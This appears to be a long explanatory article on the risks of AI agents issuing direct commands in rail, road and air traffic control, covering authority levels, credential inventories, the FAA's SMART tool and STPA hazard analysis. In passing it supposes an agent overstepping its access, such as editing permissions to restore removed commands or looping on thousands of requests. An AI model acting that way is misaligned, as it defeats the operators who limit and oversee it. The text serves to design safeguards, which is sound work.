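# AI agents in transport control chains: the risks of direct action and how to limit it

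## How transport is controlled and where an AI agent can act

Railways, road networks and airspace all depend on control systems that determine which vehicles may move, where and when. A control chain is the sequence of people, software and equipment that turns a transport decision into physical movement. It runs from the person who draws up a timetable to the motor that moves a set of points (the movable rails that steer a train at a junction), the lamp that turns green or the brake that grips a wheel. Ordinary software has issued many of the commands in between for decades. The newer proposal is to let AI agents issue some of them. These agents are mostly programs built on large language models, and they can read a free-text report, decide what to do and do it through other software.

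Such agents have almost no working record in transport control. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 families of studies, released up to August 2026, on transport systems built around large AI models. In 14 of them, the system acted, received the result and changed a later decision because of it. Thirteen of those 14 ran in simulation and one in a controlled real-world trial. None had reached sustained routine service. Anyone judging an agent today therefore has to rely on evidence from simulations, robotaxis and older automation, all of which differ somewhat from an agent in routine transport control.

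### The layers of a control chain

In the top layer, planning, staff set timetables, standing signal plans and maintenance closures, often months ahead. The next layer down is dispatch, which responds to events on the day. Road and air operators usually call it traffic management. Rail Engineer's *inside a rail operations centre* gives typical examples from a British control room, where controllers turn some trains back early or add station stops when trains run off schedule.

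Local control turns those decisions into commands for particular equipment, such as the signals at one junction. Below it, safety protection blocks dangerous commands or stops a vehicle, overriding the layers above if necessary. On a railway, this layer consists mainly of interlocking and train protection. Interlocking is logic that lets a signal clear only when the route ahead is safe, and Britain's rail regulator, ORR, calls it the key safety-critical component of signalling. Train protection brakes a train that passes a red signal. The last layer is the actuator, such as a points motor, lamp, brake or rudder.

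The boundaries between these layers are less clear in real installations. On a driverless metro, for example, one suite of computers may do the work of three layers. The division is still useful because a mistake made in planning leaves much more time to catch it than the same mistake made at the actuator.

### Three ordinary commands

Suppose a train has to leave the main line for a branch. The movement is already in the timetable, and dispatch has confirmed that the train is running. A signaller selects the signals where the route begins and ends. The interlocking checks for conflicting routes, moves the points and holds the first signal at red until detectors confirm that the points are in position. Then the signal clears and the driver moves off. Under the Australian rail rules published by RailSafe, an operator using a panel with one button per route waits for a flashing light to turn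 steady, then checks that the signals have cleared. For routine movements, many control centres leave the signaller's step to automatic route-setting software, which works from the timetable with no human input.

The signaller can cancel the route until a train is closely approaching the signal. After that, RailSafe forbids the signaller to change the signal to a more restrictive indication unless a condition affecting the network requires it, because a driver who has already seen green may not have enough room to brake.

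Changing the lights on a city street involves fewer people. Engineers prepare signal plans, the traffic centre selects one, and a controller in a roadside cabinet runs it phase by phase. Before the side street gets its green, the controller holds the main road's green for a minimum time, shows amber for a few seconds and then, at most junctions, briefly shows red in all directions. A separate monitor watches the lamp circuits and forces the junction into a safe mode if conflicting greens appear together. Many cities also let software adjust the timings. SCOOT and SCATS, two long-established systems cited in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025), do this in real time by preset rules tied to road sensors, and nobody approves the individual changes.

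Rerouting an aircraft involves more people. When a line of thunderstorms blocks the planned route, a flow manager or the airline's dispatcher plans a way around it. An air traffic controller checks the new route against other traffic and issues a clearance by radio or text message. The pilot reads back the clearance and enters the route into the flight management computer, and the autopilot turns the aircraft. Conflict alerts on the controller's display and collision-avoidance equipment on board provide the protection layer.

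In aviation, two trained people can each stop a bad reroute before the aircraft turns. A train driver may spot a wrong route from the indicator beside the signal, though perhaps too late to stop before the points. Street traffic signals have no one in a similar position. Replacing the air traffic controller with an agent would therefore remove an existing human check. Letting an agent choose signal plans in place of SCOOT would not, but it would replace rules an engineer can inspect with choices that nobody wrote down in advance.

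The protection layer also does not cover everything that control staff do. *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), examines tasks in which the signaller's decision is "by design, the main barrier" against an accident. One such task is answering telephone calls from farm crossings. In June 2015 a signaller in Shropshire told a tractor driver that it was safe to cross, believing the call came from a different crossing about six miles away. A train was approaching on a line with a 90 mph limit, and its driver saw the tractor finish crossing about 45 to 90 metres ahead.

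When equipment fails, staff have to do more of this unprotected work. RAIB's *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction, near Bletchley, Buckinghamshire* (2026) concerns an empty train that broke down in June 2025 and had to travel against the normal direction of traffic. Signalling staff chose a path without realising that it was invalid, their checks missed the error, and the signaller authorised the driver to pass a red signal. The train derailed at 15 mph on points set in an unsafe position for it. Nobody was hurt. An agent that took over this work would give orders with little or no engineered protection, and it would do so in the abnormal conditions where a flexible system that can read language looks most attractive.

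### What makes an AI agent different

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and issuing them through tools or control interfaces. Tools here are other programs the agent can call, such as a database, a simulator or the software that changes a signal plan. Han and colleagues list control commands that affect real systems, such as switching traffic signals, as one ordinary kind of action for agents, alongside writing reports and running code.

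A fixed program like automatic route setting follows rules that its engineers wrote. It can be wrong, but someone can read the rules and say what it will do with a given input. A timetable optimiser searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective. Railway traffic management software is similar. According to *Command, controlling and signalling*, it takes data from several systems, finds where trains will conflict, and produces plans or options to resolve the conflict. The designers still decide what form the answer takes. A learned driving system gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can read its rules, but its only outputs are steering, acceleration and braking.

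Nobody can inspect an agent built on a language model and tell how it will behave, and the agent also has a much longer list of possible actions. It may query a detector, read a message about roadworks, run a simulation, change a signal plan and then change it back, in an order that no designer specified. Operators want this flexibility because roadworks messages and police reports do not fit a fixed program's input format. It also makes the agent harder to test, because a tester cannot simply work through a list of inputs.

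The term "agent" is not perfectly clear-cut. Researchers also use it for controllers that learn by trial and error to pick the next signal phase at a junction, and these also pursue a goal over many steps. Sabir and colleagues complain that comparing all these systems under one label hides differences in their authority and in how well they have been tested. For someone deciding on a deployment, the label matters less than what happens between the software's output and the equipment.

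Direct action is a command that reaches equipment or a vehicle without a person approving it first. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of office-style automations, distinguishes three designs, in which the model's output triggers an outside action immediately, passes through a logical test first, or waits for human approval. The first two are direct action. A software test may make a command much safer, but it does not determine what happens if a harmful command passes.

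An agent's authority is the set of commands it can put into effect, regardless of its written role. An "advisory" agent has the authority to change signals if its login lets it upload signal plans. Authority ranges from none to repeated action within stated limits, and an agent can have different degrees of authority for different commands.

Under these definitions, a robotaxi is useful evidence even if its driving software has no language model. The software steers and brakes on public roads, and nobody approves each movement. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US Department of Transportation paper written with a NASA safety project, places driverless taxis under full automation, in which the system carries out its mission independently. The National Academies' *Transforming Transportation* (2026) reports that numerous companies have put automated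 vehicles into paid service. Their record can therefore show what happens when people learn of a machine's actions after the fact, including how the machine stops, who takes over and what regulators demand.

It transfers only in part, though. Those vehicles run in specified areas and conditions, in fleets that their technology providers control or manage, and a driving system that never receives emails from roadworks contractors cannot misread them. A bad command from a traffic centre can also reach every driver on a road, whereas a robotaxi's bad command moves only that vehicle. Yu and colleagues write that operators are responsible for the safety of their vehicles, while policymakers are collectively responsible for infrastructure such as traffic signals and air traffic control, and must weigh safety against efficiency and cost.

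### Where an agent can enter, and how long a mistake stays correctable

A command's time budget is the time between its proposal and the last moment when stopping or reversing it still prevents harm. The table gives rough orders of magnitude, and individual commands can fall well outside them.

| Layer | What an agent could do there | Typical time to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Draft timetables, signal plans or closure dates | Months to days |
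| Dispatch or traffic management | Reroute traffic, hold or turn back trains, choose diversions | Hours to minutes |
| Local control | Set a route, change a signal phase or a displayed speed limit | Minutes to seconds |
| Safety protection | Alter the data or settings that protection uses; in principle, replace its logic | Milliseconds once a hazard exists |
| Actuator | Command a motor, brake or control surface directly | Milliseconds; after that, only stopping distance |

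Public transport operators have so far used language models mainly near the top of this table or outside the control chain. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) covers route advice during disruptions, passenger information and a planned upgrade to the Chicago Transit Authority's chat service. A wrong answer from one of these systems can strand a passenger, but the systems do not control railway points.

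Months of slack help only if someone checks the data during that time, and an error in stored data can pass down the chain unnoticed. This happened with older automation on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, where the signalling system sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speeds, and onboard equipment supervises the driver against them. The investigation report, *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), found that on 20 October 2017 four trains ran while the system was not sending data on temporary speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the restriction was 30 km/h. The onboard equipment could not enforce the restriction because it had not received it. An AI agent maintaining such data in an office could weaken this layer of protection without sending any commands to a train.

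Most work on agents at the local control level concerns traffic signals. Han and colleagues describe several systems in which a language model reasons over current traffic and selects the next signal phase. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a more cautious design. In its simulation, a conventional prediction model proposes each action, and the program calls the language model only when queues or waiting times jump, or when the two best phases score almost equally. If the language model's answer is malformed, the program discards it and keeps the conventional proposal. A safety filter then checks the selected action. Software can run checks like these in seconds, but a person can rarely read a recommendation, understand the junction and disagree in that time.

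Agents can also act at the lowest level of the control chain. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, cites tests on physical hardware in which a software bridge gave a language model a drone's flight functions as tools. But the survey finds that the dominant pattern in robotics is hierarchical, which usually means that the model picks a task and a faster conventional controller performs it. Sabir and colleagues similarly argue that fast safety-critical loops in transport should default to verified specialist controllers whenever nobody can bound the model's delay or uncertainty. That seems right on current evidence, because a model that may take half a second or ten seconds to answer cannot do a job with a deadline in milliseconds.

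### An invented traffic centre

The following example and its numbers are invented. A city's traffic centre runs an agent built on a language model. The agent reads road detectors, camera feeds, police messages and notices of roadworks, and its goal is to keep traffic moving safely. It can change signal plans at junctions, set variable speed limits on the ring road, and close or reopen lanes in a road tunnel. It issues 500 commands a day, about one every three minutes, and most are small changes to signal plans.

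Some cities are moving partway in this direction. Dubai is connecting all its traffic signals to one management centre, and its transport authority plans to use AI to predict congestion from cameras and existing systems and adjust signal timings, according to Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026). The invented agent controls more than signals, because the extra commands show the difficulty better. A poor signal plan usually delays some drivers by a few minutes, and an operator can restore the old one. If the agent reopens a tunnel lane while a broken-down car is still in it, an operator has only until the next vehicle arrives to correct the mistake.

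All 500 commands leave the same software through the same network connection, and neither separates the harmless commands from the dangerous ones. The city therefore has to decide which commands may take effect without human involvement and what safeguards are needed between the agent and the equipment.

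## Listing what the agent can command and removing what it does not need

The traffic centre's agent is meant to keep traffic moving safely, but the logins and connections set up during installation determine what it can do. An installer in a hurry may give it an engineer's login because that login works with everything. The agent can then issue every command the engineer could, including some that nobody meant it to use. Removing those commands takes little effort and leaves the city with fewer commands to make safe by other means.

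### Taking the inventory

Staff begin by listing every credential, tool and interface the agent has. A credential is whatever another system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or a digital key. The list should include accounts the agent shares with people and any connection the supplier keeps open for maintenance.

For each entry, staff write down every command it permits. They should check the permission settings of the receiving system, because the account a tool uses may allow far more than the tool's description suggests. For example, a tool called "read junction status" may use an account that can also change the junction's timings, and an agent that can run its own code could use that account directly. If staff are unsure whether a command is permitted, they can try it on a test copy of the system with the agent's credentials.

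Some commands are easy to miss. Editing stored data that other software sends out, such as the speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line, is a command. So is emailing a roadworks crew that a lane is closed, because the crew may rely on the email and walk into the road.

Next, staff compare the list of commands with the agent's task. The city needs to define that task as a set of specific jobs, such as retiming signals when a queue builds up, because a broad goal like "keep traffic moving safely" would justify almost any command. Staff can check control-room logs to see which commands operators used for the same jobs over the past year. The logs contain little about rare emergencies, so someone has to justify separately any command that rarely appears in them.

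Finally, staff remove the agent's permission to send commands it does not need. They do this in the receiving system, then check that it rejects those commands. Deleting a command from the agent's written instructions is not enough, because the agent's login still allows it. Staff should also repeat the inventory after software updates, which can add commands to an existing login.

The table shows how this might go for the invented agent.

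| What the agent holds | What it permits | What the task needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's login to the signal system | Choose stored plans, adjust green times, upload new plans, change minimum greens and amber times | Choose stored plans, adjust green times | Remove the rest |
| Ring-road sign system | Set speed limits, blank signs, display free text | Set speed limits | Remove the rest |
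| Tunnel control system | Close and reopen lanes, run ventilation fans | Close and reopen lanes | Remove fans; reopening needs a closer look |
| Camera system | View, turn cameras, delete recordings | View | Make read-only |
| Control-room mailbox | Read and send messages | Read | Remove sending |
| Shared maintenance account | Restart servers, edit permissions | Nothing | Remove first |

The city removes the maintenance account first because an agent that can edit permissions can restore all the other access the city has removed. The command to reopen tunnel lanes is a harder case because it is the most dangerous in the table, but the task requires it, so the comparison alone gives no reason to remove it.

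### Four levels of authority

Once the list contains only the commands the task needs, the city has to decide how much freedom the agent gets with each one. The August 2026 review by Sabir and colleagues provides a scale for this, from A0 to A3.

At A0 the system has no authority to act. One system in the review, which scored a simulated car's driving during training while a separate program drove, would belong here. At A1 the system produces something a person could act on, but someone or something else implements it. TransitGPT, for example, writes code to analyse public transport timetables and leaves the user to decide what to do with the answer. A2 is bounded delegated execution, in which the system itself carries out a limited action. LaMPilot does this in simulation by writing short programs that call a fixed set of driving manoeuvres. A3 is repeated execution within a defined operational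 envelope, meaning the stated places, conditions, commands and times in which the agent may act.

The city's agent acts repeatedly, issuing 500 commands a day. But the city deployed it without first defining an envelope, so the agent does not qualify for A3 or fit properly anywhere else on the scale.

The scale works best when each command is graded separately, because a single grade for the whole agent would hide the command that matters most. The city might put signal timing at A3, speed limits at A2 and tunnel reopening at A1.

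Under the review's definition of A1, either an outside person or another system can implement the agent's advice. If a second program automatically carries out whatever the agent recommends, the arrangement is direct action despite its A1 label.

### When staff accept advice by routine

An advisory agent can gain authority without any change to its permissions. Suppose an operator studies the agent's first hundred recommendations and finds them sensible. By the thousandth, the operator may accept them after a glance, so that whatever the agent proposes happens even though its login still cannot change a signal.

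A high acceptance rate does not prove that this has occurred, because operators also accept good advice. Stronger signs are that they accept complicated recommendations within a couple of seconds, or cannot say what would have made them refuse. Operators also need some information about the traffic that did not come from the agent, or they have nothing to check its account against. How well people review under load belongs to checkpoint design, but the inventory should at least record who can refuse each recommendation and on what basis.

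### SMART, an advisory system in live use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, has been using an advisory AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) since 21 September 2026. The startup Air Space Intelligence built it. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) quotes a former FAA airspace manager who says no other country has a working tool like it.

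MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* describes SMART as predictive AI that analyses about 200 data streams, including flight paths, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, and makes routing and scheduling recommendations. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". SMART is useful here as evidence about advisory authority, but much less useful as evidence about how language models behave, because it is not known to be a language-model agent.

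The FAA first used SMART in the airspace around Washington and extended it on 10 November to all 22 en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to implement them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

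On paper this is a clear case of A1, with people at three points between the software and the aircraft. It is less clear whether the last of them can meaningfully refuse. The controllers' union said in September that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, Nelson reports in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*. Lawmakers said they had heard from several sources that frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. A manager who does not know how a recommendation was produced can still reject it, but may have no reason to.

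SMART's advice also goes to airlines. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit (MeriTalk, *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*). An airline that changes its flight plan on SMART's advice has acted before local management at a control centre makes any decision. An inventory of an advisory system therefore has to list everyone who receives the advice.

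An agent's jobs may also expand. The FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights cancelled in bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure, according to Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. Each added job warrants a new list of what the agent can command, even if the system stays advisory.

#### What the Washington trial found

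The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights during the initial period, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. If the FAA's figures are right, the total savings were 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons over 50 days.

These figures come from the agency, and the press accounts of them do not explain how it estimated what each flight would have done without SMART. They also measure efficiency, whereas a safety evaluation would need to measure how often the advice was wrong, how often facilities refused it, and whether the refused recommendations were the wrong ones.

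Besides, 180 reroutes is a small sample, fewer than four a day. If SMART gave harmful advice in one of every 60 reroutes on average, and each case was independent, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing 180 good reroutes in a row. So even a perfect trial record could not have ruled out a fault rate that would be alarming across a whole country.

Ortutay and Funk, citing a government fact sheet, report that the FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, while SMART is meant to help planners use the narrow gaps between storms. Using those gaps produces the savings, but it also leaves less margin if the forecast is wrong and a gap closes early.

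#### The request for an audit

House Democrats sent two letters in October. In one, they asked the Department of Transportation and the FAA to pause SMART. In the other, dated 13 October, 23 members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate SMART and the larger traffic-flow platform it belongs to.

MeriTalk reports that the audit letter's signatories asked how the FAA had assessed the safety risks, how it planned to test and certify the systems, and whether it had measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also questioned holding the first trial in the congested airspace around the capital, and worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That concern applies more to language models than to forecasting software, although a confident but wrong forecast could mislead a planner just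 as badly.

Another letter on 24 November complained that the FAA had gone nationwide 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. At the December hearing, Bedford said that aviation stakeholders had asked to try the tool on other routes, that a safety officer was embedded in the project, and that the software was separate from the systems controllers use. When a congressman pressed him for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand, he named none. The separation is a good reason to think that a fault in SMART would not directly disturb air traffic control, but it does not show that SMART's advice is good.

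### Did SMART cause the November ground stop?

On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, the FAA halted nearly all US departures for more than four hours. The disruption affected over 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. People asked about the new AI system.

The earliest answers were cautious. Jalopnik's *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop Definitely Not Because Of New AI Air Traffic* quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin saying that afternoon that "we can't rule out anything at this point". When reporters asked again about AI, he said officials were looking at it. Ortutay and Funk report that he also said that day there was no indication of a link. The two statements are compatible, since officials can check for a link before they have evidence of one. Duffy, the FAA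 and Air Space Intelligence all denied that SMART was responsible.

Later accounts agree on the basic mechanism. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing a device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A flood of messages then spread through the network and disrupted communications and data at control centres. The accounts disagree about why it happened:

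- Bedford blamed a bad installation and an improper configuration. In his testimony, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the technician did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the installation through.
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse.
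- Duffy and Cisco, which made one of the two types, said the equipment can work together if someone integrates it properly. Cisco's own analysis found that L3Harris had placed devices with a certain broadcasting feature switched on in the wrong part of the network, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the installed device, said that it worked as L3Harris had configured it.

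Each company blames someone else, so none of their accounts settles the matter. 97.1 The River's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that L3Harris did not explain why 68 devices of the same model were already running without trouble. Bedford's version rests on a preliminary analysis, and Duffy has asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Duffy said on the day that the failure affected all the en-route centres, but the FAA later put the number at 17 of 22.

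None of these disputes implicates SMART, and the companies blaming one another would have had an obvious interest in mentioning it. The FAA argues that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. That argument is reasonable, and an outside auditor could check it against an inventory of SMART's accounts and connections.

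The failure shows that an inventory of commands can miss the risk an agent poses to shared systems. The device in Arkansas had no authority over any aircraft, yet its traffic on a shared network led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. An agent that can only read data could cause similar trouble if it got stuck in a loop and sent thousands of requests to a server that signals or radar also depend on. The inventory should include the networks and servers the agent shares with operational equipment, and how much load it can put on them.

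### Where an agent belongs in a control network

Guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment, gives a second way to sort the list. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, published it in December 2025. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK helped to write it. One of its examples is automated road traffic.

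The guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Level 0 contains the sensors and motors, level 1 the local controllers, level 2 the supervision of a single process, and level 3 the supervision of a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the guidance, predictive machine learning is typically found at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from equipment at the lower levels.

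In a city, the lamps and road detectors would be at level 0, the roadside cabinet at level 1 and the traffic centre's control software at about level 3. The invented agent is a language model that sends commands from level 3 down to the cabinets, well below where the guidance places language models. These placements describe common practice and are not binding, but a city that departs from them should be able to explain why.

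The guidance is much firmer about safety, saying that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. The city then has to decide which of its commands are safety decisions. Choosing between two stored signal plans probably isn't one, as long as the roadside controller still enforces minimum greens and blocks conflicting ones. Reopening a tunnel lane is a safety decision, because the agent would be deciding that no broken-down car or maintenance worker is still there. The agent can recommend reopening the lane, and an operator who has checked the cameras can give the command.

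The same guidance tells owners to consider whether an established technology already meets the need before they turn to AI. Such a technology may be enough for some commands in the table. If the only job is to adjust green times to traffic, a city could use SCOOT or SCATS and give the agent no authority over signals.

### Narrowing the authority that remains

For the commands that survive, the city needs to write the operational envelope. Sabir and colleagues adapt the idea from automated driving, where engineers define the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. Their list of what an envelope should contain is practical, and for the invented agent's signal commands it might read:

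- Place: 40 named junctions, none of them next to a railway level crossing.
- Traffic and weather: normal traffic, no flooding or ice.
- Data: detector readings less than 60 seconds old.
- Permitted actions: choosing a stored plan, or adjusting its green times.
- Versions: only the model and tools that the city has tested.
- Supervision: a trained operator on duty.
- Fallback: a working fixed-time plan stored in every cabinet.
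- Excluded cases: evacuations, and any junction under police control.

Something other than the agent has to check these conditions, because if the envelope exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent itself must notice when it has left it. The review proposes a gateway that checks authority, data and hard constraints before any command goes through.

Within the envelope, the city should grant the agent permission for each type of command separately. This is difficult if the control system's logins offer only "operator" and "administrator" roles, and the city may then have to put a small program between the agent and the control system to block any command that isn't permitted.

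A rate limit caps how much can go wrong before anyone notices. Suppose the agent gets stuck and sends one command a second, and the operator takes ten minutes to spot it. Without a limit, the agent will have sent 600 commands. A limit of 60 an hour, spread evenly, cuts that to about ten and is still well above the average rate of an agent that sends 21 an hour. Commands that restore the approved plan should not count towards the limit, or the agent could use up its allowance on faulty commands and be unable to reverse them.

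Even if each command can change the length of a green light by at most ten seconds, six commands in a row can change it by a minute. The city should therefore also limit the total change from the timings its engineers approved.

The city can give the agent permissions that expire. For example, it might let the agent control signals around a stadium until midnight on match day, after which the receiving system rejects those commands. Without an end time, temporary permissions tend to stay in place because removing them is nobody's job. The effect of a command can also expire, so that a junction returns to its stored plan after 30 minutes unless the agent renews the change. This is a good default for signal timings, but it is dangerous for lane closures because the lane could reopen while a car is still stuck in it. The city has to decide which state is safe to return to for each command. If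 that depends on what is happening in the road, the timer should alert an operator.

The agent should have a separate account in each system, which it shares with no person or other program. Staff can then cut off its access to the tunnel without losing its help with signals, and the logs will show which commands came from the agent. If the agent uses an operator's login, an investigator may not be able to tell which of them closed a lane.

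### What a narrow agent cannot do

These restrictions make the agent less useful in unusual situations, when operators most want its flexibility. Sabir and colleagues find that language models do not replace specialist forecasting models for steady, predictable traffic. They expect language models to have a stronger role where incident reports, temporary closures or conflicting records change what the numbers mean. A flood during a marathon is one such case, and the envelope above excludes it.

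At the December hearing, Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Washington's Reagan National Airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. This is hypothetical but plausible, and SMART would have needed no authority over any aircraft to do it.

The city can do something similar by letting the agent read and advise broadly while limiting what it can command. During the flood, the agent could still read the police messages, work out which roads were closed and draft signal plans for an operator to approve. Engineers could also prepare emergency permissions in advance, which an operator can switch on for an hour. In Virtual Traffic Police, a simulated system in the review, a language model adjusts the settings of conventional signal controllers when an unforeseen incident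 occurs, and those controllers continue to run the junctions.

These arrangements recover only part of the loss. Operators will have more to approve when they are already busiest, and some good decisions will come too late. Staff may also start switching on the emergency permissions every morning to save time, which would restore the broad authority the city had removed.

I would still accept that cost for now.

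## Working out what a wrong command can do

Every command left on the city's list has a legitimate use but can also cause harm. Closing a tunnel lane normally protects a broken-down car, but if the agent closes the neighbouring lane by mistake, the lane signals send traffic towards the car. Engineers use hazard analysis to find cases like this in advance. One method that suits software well is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out on a real project.

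Older methods mostly look for parts that might break and estimate how often they will. They can miss accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both behaved as designed, but nobody had told the software's designers to allow for the false signals. An AI agent can cause the same sort of accident by sending a wrong command while the server, the network and the signals are all working.

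### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysis starts with losses, which are harms that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the tunnel, the city might list death or injury, damage to vehicles or the tunnel, and the loss of a route through the city, including for ambulances.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Hazards describe only what the city can influence, such as whether a lane with a stopped car in it is open, and not whether the next driver is looking at a phone. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which makes the definition circular. They also warn against entries such as "camera fails", because this is only one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from it may overlook others.

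Three hazards are enough for the tunnel example:

- H1: Vehicles can enter a lane that contains a stopped vehicle, debris or a person.
- H2: Vehicles meet a closed lane with too little distance to stop or change lanes.
- H3: Traffic is standing in the tunnel with no clear lane out.

Reversing each hazard gives a rule for the whole system. H1, for example, becomes the rule that vehicles must not be able to enter a lane that contains a stopped vehicle, debris or a person.

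Next, staff draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what, and what information comes back. In the tunnel, the operator can command both the agent and the tunnel control system. The agent can also command the tunnel control system, which changes the signals above the lanes. Drivers respond to those signals, and cameras and road detectors send information back up. An arrow on the diagram means only that a command can be sent, not that it will be followed. Drivers may ignore a red cross above a lane, for example.

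The diagram alone can expose faults. Suppose the tunnel system confirms that it has received a command but never reports whether the red cross lit up. If the lamp has failed, the agent will treat an open lane as closed. The diagram also shows that the operator and the agent can send conflicting commands to the same lane, so the city has to decide whose command takes priority.

### Four ways to get one command wrong

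Staff then go through the commands one by one, looking for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas give four types, and the table applies them to closing a tunnel lane. The tunnel has two lanes in each direction, and a car has broken down in the right-hand lane. The times in the table are invented, and real ones would depend on traffic speed and how far ahead drivers can see.

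| Type | What goes wrong | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A needed command is not given | The agent does not close the right lane while the car is in it (H1) | The agent must close any lane that contains a stopped vehicle |
| A harmful command is given | The agent closes the left lane while the car is in the right lane (H1, H3) | The agent must not close a lane if that leaves traffic without a clear one |
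| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent closes the right lane before the signs further back have warned drivers (H2), or long after the car has stopped (H1) | The agent must start the warnings within 10 seconds of the car stopping, and close the lane 10 seconds after that |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The closure ends while a recovery crew is in the lane (H1), or continues after the lane is clear and a queue fills the tunnel (H3) | The closure must last until an operator confirms that the lane is empty; the agent must alert the operator when the lane appears clear |

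Each entry lists the agent, the command, the type of error, the situation and the hazard. The situation matters most. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that commands a shift into park while the vehicle is moving. The same command is harmless in a stationary vehicle, so the engineers need to prevent it only when the vehicle is moving.

A mechanism that blocks bad commands cannot enforce the constraint in the first row, because when the agent fails to act there is no command to block. The city would need another safeguard, such as a separate alarm that alerts the operator to stopped vehicles. The timing constraint is a compromise, since drivers need a warning before the lane closes, but the stopped car remains in an open lane during that warning. Engineers should decide the timing in advance and not leave it to the agent.

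The last row is relevant even though the city has reserved reopening for the operator, because some control systems could cancel a closure when the software that ordered it goes offline. If the tunnel system does this, restarting the agent would reopen the lane without anyone sending a reopen command. If staff instead treat closing and reopening as two separate, instant commands, the analysis would still cover this danger as a reopening that comes too early.

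Staff should include a dangerous command in the analysis even if an existing safeguard ought to catch it, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard is broken or does not suit the situation.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a command is either missing or sent, and a command that is sent can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the types, and the analysts still have to think of the situations in which a command would be dangerous. An engineer who has never worked in a tunnel may not know that recovery crews sometimes walk back into a lane to collect a cone, so the people who operate the tunnel and clear its breakdowns should take part in the analysis.

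The final step is to work out what could cause each unsafe command, and what could stop a correct command from taking effect. The agent might close the wrong lane because the police count lanes from the left and the tunnel system counts them from the right. It might also act on a frozen camera image or a false report sent by an attacker. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly because newcomers can get stuck on it and partly because it helps reviewers find gaps. With an AI agent, the causes also include errors by the language model itself, which are much harder to list.

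### Rating each command

The city will end up with dozens of constraints and needs to know which matter most. Yu and colleagues use the usual definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. The city can estimate severity, but nobody can give a credible probability that the agent will close the wrong lane, because such agents have almost no record in transport control. Leveson and Thomas object more generally that these calculations assume failures occur at random, which software errors do not.

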